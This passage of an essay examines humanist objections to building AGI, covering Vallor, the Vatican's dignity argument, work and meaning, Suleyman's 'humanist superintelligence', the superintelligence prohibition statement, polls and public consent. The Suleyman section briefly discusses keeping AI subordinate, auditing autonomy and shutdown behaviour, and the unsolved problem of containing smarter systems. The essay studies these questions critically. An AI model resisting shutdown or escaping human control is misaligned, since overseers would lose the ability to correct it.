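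Vallor (2024), in *The Danger Of Superhuman AI Is Not What You Think*, calls talk of "superhuman" AI a dangerous ideology, whether the speaker is excited or terrified. She argues, roughly, that companies define intelligence by its output, as OpenAI's charter does when it defines AGI by economically valuable work. When machines produce more of that output than people do, people conclude that the machines are superior, trust their own judgement less and hand over more decisions. In her view, the definition is mistaken and does damage because people believe it. *The AI Mirror*, a review of her book in the Stanford Social Innovation Review, quotes her prediction that people will hear over and over that they are "slower, weaker, less reliable" than their AI mirrors.

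This objection applies most strongly to enhancement and succession. De Garis and Minsky both measured people by how quickly they handle bits, which machines do well. Vallor instead borrows the Spanish philosopher José Ortega y Gasset's idea that human beings have no fixed nature and have to keep making themselves by choosing what to care about. On this view, a person who lets a machine make those choices hasn't been enhanced, even if the machine chooses well.

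She has some evidence that people lose abilities they hand over. Krzysztof Budzyń and colleagues (2025), in *The Lancet Gastroenterology & Hepatology*, studied experienced doctors at four Polish centres that had started using AI to spot growths during colonoscopies. In examinations done without AI, the doctors found at least one precancerous growth in 28.4 per cent of patients in the three months before the AI arrived, and in 22.4 per cent in the three months after. The study wasn't a randomised trial, so other changes at the centres might explain part of the drop. AI does help doctors find more growths while they are using it, and a patient may reasonably prefer a worse doctor with a good machine. But the doctors seem to have lost some of their ability to manage without it, or to notice when it is wrong.

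Vallor's metaphor is weaker as an account of what AI can do. She asks whether anyone would climb an unfamiliar mountain while looking in a mirror that points backwards. But AlphaFold learned from known proteins and then predicted the shapes of proteins that nobody had studied. AlphaZero, a DeepMind program from 2017, learned chess by playing against itself, without any human games, and beat the best conventional program. Vallor could reply that the rules of chess supply the goal, while the hardest problems people face include deciding what they want. That reply works well for politics but not for cancer, where everyone agrees on the goal.

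Vallor's claim that thinking needs experience is also in dispute. Hinton has said that chatbots already have subjective experience. Vallor told Nautilus that he is "so far out over his skis", because brains and AI models resemble each other only superficially. Neither has a test that could convince the other, but her main objection doesn't depend on this dispute. People don't think less of a sprinter because a motorcycle is faster, and they wouldn't have to think less of a mathematician because a machine, conscious or not, proves more theorems. People who take pride in being clever, perhaps including many who build AI, may find this harder to accept about thinking than about running.

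### The Catholic argument from dignity

The Catholic Church has argued about what people are for during earlier industrial changes. In 1891 Pope Leo XIII wrote *Rerum Novarum*, an encyclical (a formal letter of papal teaching) on factory workers and their employers. He insisted that a wage should be enough to live on, even if a desperate worker would accept less. Two Vatican departments published a long note on AI in January 2025. A few months later the new pope chose the name Leo partly because of the 1891 letter, and told the cardinals that AI was another industrial revolution.

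The Vatican's *Antiqua et Nova* (2025) says that in AI research, "intelligence" means producing appropriate responses, however they are produced. In a human being, it says, intelligence belongs to the whole person, who has a body, a history and relationships, and who wants to know what is true and good. Its examples include a friend who knows the right word to say and an artisan who sees a form in raw material that others miss. It concludes that AI is a product of human intelligence, not an artificial form of it.

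A case against succession follows from what they write about dignity:

1. A person's worth doesn't depend on skills, achievements or success. It is the same for an unconscious patient as for a Nobel Prize winner.
2. So a person who loses abilities loses no worth.
3. So people also lose no worth when something with greater abilities appears, and its arrival can't be a reason for them to make way.

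Catholics accept the first premise because they believe God created people in his image, but many people without a religion accept it too. A hospital that saved its cleverest patients first would horrify almost everyone, and human rights apply to newborns, who can do very little. Peter Singer, the best-known philosopher to reject the premise, thinks that how wrong it is to kill a being depends partly on its abilities, such as being aware of itself over time. He accepts that killing a newborn is therefore less wrong than killing an adult, which most people find much harder to believe than the premise.

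The argument supports human dignity, but it doesn't show that a machine could never have dignity too. For that, the Vatican also claims that AI is "a tool, not a person" and that no AI application can genuinely feel empathy. It supports these claims partly by pointing out that AI has no body, though a company could try to change that by building robots. In one place the departments write more cautiously that AI "cannot currently replicate moral discernment". Later in the note they treat putting a human artefact in God's place as idolatry, which fairly describes de Garis's religious awe at the creatures he hoped to build.

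The same premise weakens one reason for enhancement, since people who are sure of their worth don't need to become cleverer to deserve respect. It doesn't weaken the wish to live longer. The departments write that people can learn a great deal from an illness, which is true but offers little comfort to someone dying. Elsewhere they rejoice that technology has "remedied countless evils". Habermas and Fukuyama had earlier worried about what enhancement might do to equality between people, whereas the Vatican's argument starts with why people are equal.

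The Vatican answers the promise of abundance by criticizing what Pope Francis called the "technocratic paradigm", the belief that technology alone can solve the world's problems. Sen's famines, in which people starved while there was food, are a good example of what this belief misses. The Vatican departments accept that AI could help agriculture or raise living standards, but they don't count growth as progress if it makes inequality and conflict worse. Amodei comes close to accepting this standard in his own remarks about the developing world.

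Leo XIV then devoted his first encyclical to the subject. The Vatican's *Encyclical Letter “Magnifica Humanitas” of Pope Leo XIV* (2026) records that he signed it on 15 May 2026, exactly 135 years after *Rerum Novarum*, and that it concerns "safeguarding the human person in the time of artificial intelligence". *In first encyclical, Pope Leo urges world to 'disarm' AI* (2026), from the US bishops' conference (USCCB), reports his call to "disarm" AI. It also includes the most distinctive idea Christianity can add to the debate, that human beings "always transcend the sum of their achievements".

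Christopher Olah, a co-founder of Anthropic, attended the presentation at the Vatican, a reminder that a developer can agree with much of the humanist objection. Someone who believes that every person has equal dignity can still think a powerful machine would serve people, so the argument from dignity rules out successionism much more clearly than it rules out AGI.

### Would people still have anything to do?

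When critics ask what people would be for once machines do the work, Altman usually answers that people have always found something to do. In *The Intelligence Age* he wrote that many of today's jobs would have looked like a waste of time a few centuries ago, and that nobody now wishes to be a lamplighter. In *The Gentle Singularity* he wrote that a subsistence farmer from a thousand years ago would think many of us have fake jobs and are only playing games. He does not fear that people will run out of things to do, because they want to create and to be useful to one another.

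History supports him up to a point, because earlier generations who expected machines to leave people idle were wrong. But AGI could do most of the new jobs too, which is why Amodei doubts that workers will recover as they did before. Altman's example of the farmer also shows only that people can find new jobs meaningful, not that anyone would pay people to do them.

In 2024 Amodei treated earning a living and finding meaning as separate problems, and thought the first would be harder to solve. On meaning, he argues that a task isn't pointless just because an AI could do it better, since most people aren't the best in the world at anything and don't seem to mind. He enjoys getting faster at cycling up a mountain, though others are much faster, and he thinks meaning comes mostly from relationships anyway. He also suggests that hunter-gatherers might have thought a life without hunting would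 be empty. In his 2026 policy essay, he gives the example of people who still devote their lives to chess, Go or climbing and are revered for it, although machines do all of these better.

Chess is a good example for him. A computer beat the world champion, Garry Kasparov, in 1997, yet by the end of 2022 a single chess website had 100 million members. Go is a weaker example. Lee Sedol, whom DeepMind's program had beaten, retired in 2019, saying that even if he became the best player, there was "an entity that cannot be defeated". The difference may be in what each person wanted from the game. Someone who plays for pleasure or company loses little when a machine plays better, but someone who hoped to find the best moves anyone could find loses their reason to play. Scientists may be more like Lee than like casual chess players, which is awkward for an industry that promises to automate science.

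Hobbies also don't make other people depend on you. In the early 1930s, Marie Jahoda, Paul Lazarsfeld and Hans Zeisel studied Marienthal, an Austrian village where most families had lost their work when the textile factory closed. The villagers had far more time to read, yet they borrowed about half as many library books as before, even after the library stopped charging. Many men could hardly say how they had spent the day. But the villagers were also poor and humiliated, and AGI's supporters say people without work need not be. Erik Lindqvist, Robert Östling and David Cesarini (2020) found that Swedes who won large sums in lotteries remained more satisfied with their lives over a decade later. But most lottery winners keep working, so the study can't show how people feel when nobody needs their work.

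Amodei has since given meaning more weight. In 2026 he wrote that people's need for meaning, purpose and agency is "ultimately more important" than their need for income. He is very optimistic that they can have it, but he thinks society has to work out how, while policy buys time. This division of labour is reasonable if society gets enough time. Amodei himself gives a reason to doubt that it will, writing in *The Adolescence of Technology* that it is "deeply unclear" whether our social and political systems are mature enough for the power they are about to receive.

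Amodei mentions several possible ways to run an economy that no longer needs human labour. In one, AI systems would give people resources according to what the systems judge worth rewarding in humans, with those judgements ultimately based on human values. He says that all the options have "tons of possible problems". This one would probably alarm the critics in this debate, because people's income would depend on an AI system's view of what people are for.

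The leaders have a stronger reply, which has little to do with work. Amodei starts from the conviction that no child should die of a preventable disease. He thinks few people would dispute this or deny that it applies to everyone's children, and he concludes that people should work together and "apply our intellects" to the problem. About 4.8 million children under five died in 2023, according to UN estimates. A parent whose child is dying won't care whether a cure came from a person or a machine, and humanists who told her to care would be losing sight of humanism's purpose.

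None of the three critics would tell her that. Weizenbaum allowed dangerous inventions for pressing needs, Vallor doesn't oppose medical software, and the Vatican welcomes cures. The moral weight of those lives is a reason to find cures, but it is a reason to build AGI only if finding them requires AGI. Most of the 4.8 million died of things that doctors already know how to prevent or treat, such as pneumonia, diarrhoea and malaria. Amodei's phrase was "our intellects", and building a machine that exceeds them needs a further justification, which is easiest to defend for diseases that nobody understands.

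### Humanist superintelligence

Mustafa Suleyman, a co-founder of DeepMind who now runs Microsoft's AI division, tries to keep the goal while accepting part of the criticism. In *Towards Humanist Superintelligence*, Suleyman (2025) announced a team to build AI that goes far beyond human performance but always serves people. He puts "human-centrism" before faster innovation and writes that the order matters. He also writes that "humans matter more than AI", which is close to what Bernard Williams argued in "The Human Prejudice".

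Suleyman rejects several things that others in the field want or accept. He doesn't want an unbounded system with a high degree of autonomy, or one designed to beat all humans at all tasks. He also rejects the story of a race to AGI, and building superintelligence as "a mountain for its own sake", which excludes curiosity as a sufficient reason. In *Toward Humanist Superintelligence*, a commentary for Project Syndicate, Suleyman (2025) is firmer. He insists on superintelligence for particular domains, such as medicine, instead of a system that can "endlessly improve", and writes that it must forever remain subordinate to humanity, which rules out AI succeeding humans.

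Otherwise he concedes little to the humanists. He promises a cheap AI companion to everyone who wants one, to help them learn, get things done and feel supported. He says it must support human connection and never replace it, but the project resembles the kind Weizenbaum objected to.

The timing gave other people reasons to doubt Suleyman. He announced the team soon after Microsoft renegotiated its contract with OpenAI, which had barred Microsoft from pursuing AGI by itself and capped the size of the models it could train (Fortune, 2025). Axios' *Microsoft launches "Humanist Superintelligence" push* (2025) took the announcement as a sign that Microsoft meant to catch up in the race. Suleyman told Semafor that accelerating at all costs would be "a crazy suicide mission", and Albergotti (2025), in *Microsoft superintelligence team promises to keep humans in charge*, reported that the company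 would put human control ahead of maximum capability. If Microsoft was behind, though, it gave up little by promising not to go as fast as possible.

Outsiders could check some of these promises. To see whether a medical system is confined to medicine, they could give it the broad tests that Hendrycks and colleagues use for AGI and check whether it also writes software and passes law exams. Suleyman's own example would probably show abilities outside medicine. He cites a Microsoft system that diagnosed 85 per cent of a set of very hard published cases, against about 20 per cent for doctors, who had to work without colleagues or reference books. Microsoft's researchers got their best results by having the system direct OpenAI's o3, a general-purpose model. The system has a specialised use, but its intelligence comes from a general model that could do many other things. Suleyman allows for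 this in the original essay, where he writes only that his systems "tend towards" the domain specific.

Auditors could test the limit on self-improvement by checking how much of Microsoft's computing power its AI systems use to design and train their successors. To test the limit on autonomy, they could check the logs for how long the systems act without a person's approval and what happens when somebody switches them off. Particle's *Mustafa Suleyman Sets 'Humanist Superintelligence' Red Lines*, a summary of his Bloomberg interview, reports that he also called for independent audits and said Microsoft would withhold superintelligence until it had proved that people could control it. If Microsoft finished a capable product and then didn't sell it, that would be the best evidence that it was keeping these commitments.

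The most important promise, that AI will stay subordinate to people, is also the hardest to check, because a system's good behavior today can't prove that it will stay subordinate forever. Suleyman acknowledges that nobody he has met, including AI developers and safety researchers, has a reassuring answer to how people will contain and align a system that keeps getting smarter than them. Yet he also promises AI that always serves our interests "regardless of the status of frontier safety and alignment research". Both statements can be true only if domain-specific systems are too limited for the unsolved problem to arise. In that case, they are more like AlphaFold than what other companies mean by superintelligence.

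Suleyman also has critics on the other side. In *Towards Humanist Superintelligence*, a post on the forum LessWrong that shares his essay, a reader calls the essay an honest attempt to grapple with the future but worries about its blanket claim that humans matter more than AI, which Suleyman might take to mean that there are no valid ethical concerns about how people treat digital minds. Somebody can put humans first and still have such concerns, as most people do with animals, but Suleyman doesn't say in the essay whether he does.

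### The motives and the objections side by side

Each motive for building AGI includes an idea of what is good for people, whether stated or not. The table compares those ideas with the humanist objections.

| Motive | Human good it assumes | Strongest humanist objection | Best reply | What remains in dispute |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Solving problems, above all disease | Health, and lives that illness doesn't cut short | Weizenbaum: a dangerous invention needs a pressing purpose that people can't readily achieve in another way | Some diseases may defeat specialised tools, and people die during any delay | Whether medicine needs AGI |
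| Abundance | Having enough without having to earn it | Vatican: technology alone doesn't bring justice, and people need more than goods | Poverty is worse than idleness, and people have always found new things to do | Whether anyone would share the wealth, and whether play and friendship can replace being needed |
| Curiosity and achievement | Knowing, and having done something great | Weizenbaum: a fascinating problem makes people forget who has to live with the solution | The wish to understand is part of human nature, and its benefits are hard to foresee | Whether understanding minds requires building more powerful ones |
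| Getting there first | Safety from reckless or tyrannical builders | Weizenbaum: believing in inevitability quiets the conscience of people who could act differently | One company that stops doesn't stop the others | Whether rivals could agree to stop and check that they had |
| Longer and enhanced lives | More time and greater abilities | Vallor: measuring people by what machines do well shrinks their idea of themselves | Wanting to live longer implies no contempt for people as they are | Where treating a person ends and redesigning one begins |
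| Succession | Intelligence or rich experience, whoever has it | Vatican: people's worth doesn't depend on ability, so they lose none when something cleverer appears | A conscious machine could matter morally too | Whether machines can be conscious, and whether that could ever justify replacing people |

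## Humanist objections: who gave permission

Even if the leaders are sincere, AGI would cure the diseases they hope it would, and people would have plenty to live for, humanists could still object that a few people are making a choice for everyone else without anyone's permission. A surgeon who operates on a patient without asking has wronged her even if the operation goes well, because the decision was hers.

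OpenAI's charter contains the sentence "Our primary fiduciary duty is to humanity." A fiduciary is someone legally bound to look after another person's interests, such as a trustee managing a child's inheritance. If the trustee does this badly, someone can sue him on the child's behalf or ask a judge to replace him. The officials who come closest to doing this for humanity are the attorneys general of California and Delaware, who supervise OpenAI's nonprofit and answer to the voters of those two states.

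The charter also leaves open who decides what counts as a benefit. In a March survey by Quinnipiac University (2026), most Americans surveyed said they would want a person involved in reading medical scans even if AI had proved more accurate. An engineer who measures benefit by correct diagnoses would overrule them. People disagree far more about whether a 150-year life or a world without paid work would be an improvement.

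The comparison with surgery is limited because the patient decides only for herself. If each of eight billion people had a veto, nobody could build even a road. The more reasonable version of the objection is that AGI needs approval through a procedure that people broadly accept even when they lose, such as an election or legislation. Critics argue that no such procedure has authorised it.

### The Statement on Superintelligence

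In October 2025 the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit whose president is Max Tegmark, turned this objection into a demand. Its *Statement on Superintelligence* calls for "a prohibition on the development of superintelligence" until scientists broadly agree that developers will build it safely and keep it under control, and until there is also "strong public buy-in". The statement doesn't oppose AI tools, which its introduction says could bring "unprecedented health and prosperity". The prohibition wouldn't cover an AGI that only matched human abilities.

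Stuart Russell, who signed the call for a prohibition, described it as a proposal to require adequate safety measures rather than a ban in the usual sense (Hardin, 2026, *Prominent Scientists, Faith Leaders, Policymakers and Artists Call for a Prohibition*). That is a fair description of the scientific condition but not of public buy-in, because the public could still refuse a superintelligence that every scientist agreed was safe. The text doesn't specify how to measure buy-in, who would enforce the prohibition, or which public would have to agree.

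The list of signatories is unusually broad. It includes Yoshua Bengio and Geoffrey Hinton, who in 2015 had found the prospect of discovery too sweet to give up. Steve Bannon, once Donald Trump's strategist, signed, as did Susan Rice, who was Barack Obama's national security adviser. Other signatories include Apple's co-founder Steve Wozniak, Prince Harry, five Nobel laureates and Paolo Benanti, who advises the pope on AI. The AI Safety Newsletter reported more than 50,000 signatures soon after the launch, and by July 2026 there were 71,390, including 5,000 through the campaign group Ekō. The total is weak evidence of public opinion, because a petition counts only the people who agree with it. The agreement between political opponents such as Bannon and Rice is more informative.

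thezvi, in *New Statement Calls For Not Building Superintelligence For Now*, sets the text beside the institute's open letter of March 2023, which asked laboratories to pause the training of their most powerful systems for six months. None did. No leading laboratory appears to have agreed since then to wait for public buy-in either.

### What the public wants

No country has held a vote on AGI, so opinion polls are the best evidence of what people would choose. The fullest is Bryson Gillette's *Opinions on Advanced AI Development* (2025), which the Future of Life Institute published. Before giving their views, respondents read a description of "superhuman AI", which said that companies such as Meta and OpenAI intended to build it and that critics warned of "extreme risks". Verasight's *A temporary pause on more powerful AI systems has broad support* and AI Policy Institute's *AI Toplines*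 (2026) asked about particular policies. El Balad's *استطلاع* (Arabic for "poll") reports a second Quinnipiac survey, from the autumn of 2026, and the Los Angeles Times' *Most Americans say AI is developing too fast, poll finds* (2026) reports one by the Associated Press and the research centre NORC. Eom, Mackey and colleagues' *U.S. Public Attitudes on Artificial Intelligence* (2026) asked about AI in general, giving self-driving cars and music recommendation apps as examples.

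| Poll | Americans surveyed | Question | Answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Verasight, July–August 2025 | 1,509 adults | A temporary pause on AI that can outperform humans at most tasks, until there are stronger regulations | 67% in favour, 16% opposed |
| Bryson Gillette, September–October 2025 | 2,000 adults | How companies should develop superhuman AI | 30% never, 34% only once they have confirmed that it is safe and controllable, 16% as normal business or as fast as possible |
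| Eom and colleagues, October 2025 | 2,519 adults | "Regardless of the potential benefits, it is wrong to create artificial intelligence" | 27% agree, 50% disagree |
| AI Policy Institute, June 2026 | 1,007 likely voters | A ban for now on AI more powerful than today's, or no regulation | 63% ban, 17% no regulation |
| The same | The same | The same ban, or mandatory safety measures | 21% ban, 66% safety measures |
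| Quinnipiac, autumn 2026 | Adults | What should happen to the development of powerful AI | 30% pause, 47% slow down, 14% same pace, 5% faster |
| AP-NORC, October 2026 | Adults | The speed of AI's development | 64% too fast, 27% about right, 8% too slow |

The AI Policy Institute, which polls on AI regulation, described the ban in almost identical words both times, yet support for it fell from 63 to 21 per cent when the alternative changed. The institute's *The AI Safety Majority* (2026) sensibly interprets the 63 per cent as rejecting a lack of rules more than wanting a prohibition. Support for a pause also varied with the options offered. Two-thirds of Verasight's respondents favoured one in a yes-or-no question that told them "some experts" had proposed it, but only 30 per cent of Quinnipiac's chose a pause when they could also choose to slow down. CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?*, on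 a poll from September 2026, likewise reports that Americans want to slow AI down but not stop it.

The largest majorities come from one-sided questions. The AI Policy Institute found that 82 per cent of respondents agreed that companies shouldn't build AI smarter than humans until they can show they can control it. People tend to agree with statements in polls, and this one mentions no drawback to waiting.

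Campaigners also overstate their poll results. At the launch of the Statement, Tegmark said that 95 per cent of Americans didn't want a race to superintelligence. His figure covered everyone except the 5 per cent who wanted superhuman AI developed as quickly as possible. It included people who would let companies develop such AI as normal business, people whose views the pollsters classed as ambiguous, and people who weren't sure.

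Still, the wording changes how many people want to stop AI much more than how many want to carry on. The share who wanted companies to keep their present pace or go faster was never much more than a third in these polls. People also share many of the leaders' motives. In the Bryson Gillette poll, 83 per cent thought curing diseases was a good reason to develop AI as capable as human experts. For superhuman AI, 66 per cent saw abundance as a good reason, 59 per cent competing with other countries, and 58 per cent ending disease, ageing and death. Most still wanted proof of safety first.

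People agree much less about who should decide. Gallup found that 54 per cent favoured the government making the rules and 53 per cent favoured companies making them together. Respondents could choose both. Only 16 per cent would let each company write its own. In the Bryson Gillette poll, technology companies came fourth, behind international scientific organisations, national regulators and independent scientific organisations.

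All of these respondents were American. Americans are about 4 per cent of humanity, and they seem to be more worried about AI than most people. When the Pew Research Center surveyed 25 countries in 2025, half of Americans were more concerned than excited about AI, compared with a median of about a third across all 25. If the complaint is that a few people are choosing for everyone, it would also apply to a majority of Americans choosing for everyone.

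### Should AGI be the goal at all?

Some researchers object to how the field came to have this goal. Blili-Hamelin, Graziul and colleagues (2025), in *Stop treating 'AGI' as the north-star goal of AI research*, describe six traps that talk of AGI makes worse:

- Illusion of consensus: people use the same word for different things and assume that they share a goal.
- Supercharging bad science: vague goals lead to claims that nobody can test.
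- Presuming value-neutrality: researchers present AGI as a purely technical target, though any idea of intelligence includes a judgement about which abilities are worth having.
- Goal lottery: money, luck or fashion leads researchers to adopt a goal that they can't otherwise justify.
- Generality debt: developers promise a system that does everything and put off deciding what it is for.
- Normalised exclusion: affected communities, other disciplines and researchers without huge computers have no say in the goals.

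OpenAI's definition of AGI looks value-neutral, but it favors paid work. It refers to "economically valuable work", so a machine that replaced accountants would bring AGI closer, while one that helped someone with the unpaid work of caring for a parent at home might not count. The people this measure affects had no part in choosing it.

Blili-Hamelin and colleagues recommend pursuing many specific goals at once and giving outsiders a bigger role in setting them. Parmy Olson, a columnist who took up their argument in the Taipei Times, suggested cutting errors in medical diagnosis by 30 per cent or raising pupils' proficiency in mathematics by 15 per cent. Anyone could check whether a company had met such a target, and patients or teachers could argue for a different one.

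Blili-Hamelin and colleagues propose "supporting and benefiting human beings" as the field's overall goal, if it must have one. The phrase is no clearer than OpenAI's mission, but they improve on that mission by asking for a democratic process in which the people affected can deliberate, dissent and hold developers to account.

A better definition of AGI, such as the one Hendrycks and colleagues built from tests of human abilities, deals with vagueness, and a defender of AGI might answer that the field needs nothing more. But Blili-Hamelin and colleagues reply that people like AGI as a goal because it gives the field one unifying vision, which conflicts with having many specific goals. They also think the word will attract hype however carefully anyone defines it. They concede that they can't rule out someone avoiding the traps while keeping the goal.

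Blili-Hamelin and colleagues make a good case for variety against making AGI the goal of the whole field, but it isn't a reason to forbid anyone from pursuing AGI. The same case applies to people who want to build AGI, who were the neglected minority in the early 2000s. Blili-Hamelin and colleagues cite the decades in which the field neglected neural networks as an example of a mistaken consensus.

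### Does using a chatbot count as consent?

Altman answers the objection about permission by saying that OpenAI involves society by releasing imperfect products early. According to Hetzner, he told the Stanford students in 2024 that OpenAI would not be a good neighbour if it built AGI "in a basement" while the world walked along blindfolded. He said people want a gradual rollout and "the ability to influence these systems".

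Users have some influence. In August 2025 OpenAI replaced GPT-4o with GPT-5 in ChatGPT, and people who had grown attached to the old model complained so much that paying customers got it back within days. But their complaints affected which chatbot they could use, not whether OpenAI went on to build something more powerful. Gradual release also gives users less influence as systems become more dangerous. Anthropic kept its Mythos model from the public for months in 2026, so during that time the public couldn't shape it by using it.

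Altman can fairly claim that releasing products has taught people about AI, but they haven't become more enthusiastic about it. Bloomberg Government's *More Than Half of US Says AI Likely to Harm Them* (2026) reports that 55 per cent of Americans expected AI to do more harm than good in their daily lives, up 11 points from a year earlier.

A related reply is that ChatGPT had about 800 million weekly users by late 2025, most of whom had chosen it freely. This is good evidence that people find the product useful, and in one way it is better evidence than a poll, since people can tell a pollster that AI should slow down without giving anything up. But people can use a product and still want limits on it, as many drivers do when they support speed limits. YouGov (2026) found that 63 per cent of Americans had used AI and that 58 per cent trusted it little or not at all. Even among daily users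 in the Bryson Gillette poll, only 39 per cent supported unrestricted development.

Consent also has to be to something specific, and the person giving it must have been able to refuse. A woman who asks ChatGPT for a recipe has agreed to its terms of service, but she hasn't agreed to the building of AGI, for herself or for anyone else. If she stops using ChatGPT, OpenAI will go on trying to build AGI, and she will live with the results just as much as people who never signed up.

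Defenders of the companies can also say, correctly, that nobody voted on the printing press, electricity or the internet. Requiring a referendum on every invention would have stopped a great deal of good. But people were able to regulate those technologies after seeing what they did, and they might not be able to do that with superintelligence. Voters have also sometimes decided on a technology in advance. In 1978 Austrians voted by 50.5 to 49.5 per cent against starting up a nuclear power station that was already built, and it never opened.

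The best version of this reply is that people in a democracy may build whatever the law allows, so elected governments have permitted AGI by not forbidding it. The complaint is then one for legislators as much as for companies. But the permission comes mostly from the US government. In the AP-NORC poll, 67 per cent of Americans disapproved of how President Trump was handling AI, and they can at least vote in US elections, while a farmer in Kenya can't.

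The hardest reply for humanists to answer concerns the people who would die while waiting for AGI. A patient whose disease only AGI could cure would die because other people hadn't yet agreed to it, and she could reasonably ask who gave *them* permission. Bostrom's calculations show that delay does harm too, so requiring consent isn't neutral. But medicine already makes patients wait while researchers test new drugs, even though a dying patient who tries an untested drug usually risks only her own life. AGI would put everyone at risk.

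Bostrom's model also implies that old people should be the keenest on superintelligence, and the polls give little sign of this. The people in the Bryson Gillette poll who would let companies go ahead with superhuman AI were disproportionately under 35. The AI Policy Institute found that 73 per cent of voters aged 65 and over were more concerned than excited about AI, against 41 per cent of those under 35. (AP-NORC found more worry among the young, so the pattern by age isn't settled.)

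### What the companies have asked the public

Altman raised the question of permission himself. In 2016 he told The New Yorker that OpenAI was planning a way for large parts of the world to elect representatives to a new governance board, because otherwise he too would wonder why these people "get to decide what happens to me". OpenAI has never held such an election.

The companies have run smaller experiments. In 2023 Anthropic and the Collective Intelligence Project, a non-profit, asked about 1,000 Americans to help write a constitution for a chatbot, meaning the principles that the company trains it to follow. Participants proposed rules and voted on one another's proposals. About half of the public's constitution overlapped with Anthropic's own. A model trained on the public's version did as well on language and mathematics tests as one trained on Anthropic's, and showed less social bias.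 The lasting effect was small. Anthropic added a principle about respecting disability rights to the constitution for its next generation of models, Claude 3.

In 2023, OpenAI offered ten grants of $100,000 to teams designing democratic ways to set rules for AI. In 2025, it asked more than 1,000 people in various countries how its models should behave. Their answers mostly agreed with its own rulebook, and it made some changes where they didn't. Both exercises dealt with how a chatbot should behave and what values it should have. OpenAI did not ask participants whether it should build AGI, and it decided for itself which suggestions to adopt.

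In 1976, Harvard wanted to build a laboratory in Cambridge, Massachusetts, for experiments that combined DNA from different species. Some scientists feared that the work could create new diseases. The city council halted the riskier experiments and appointed a board of residents, including a nurse and a structural engineer, to advise on whether to allow them. The residents spent months questioning scientists on both sides, then recommended allowing the research with stricter safeguards than the federal government required. The council wrote those safeguards into law.
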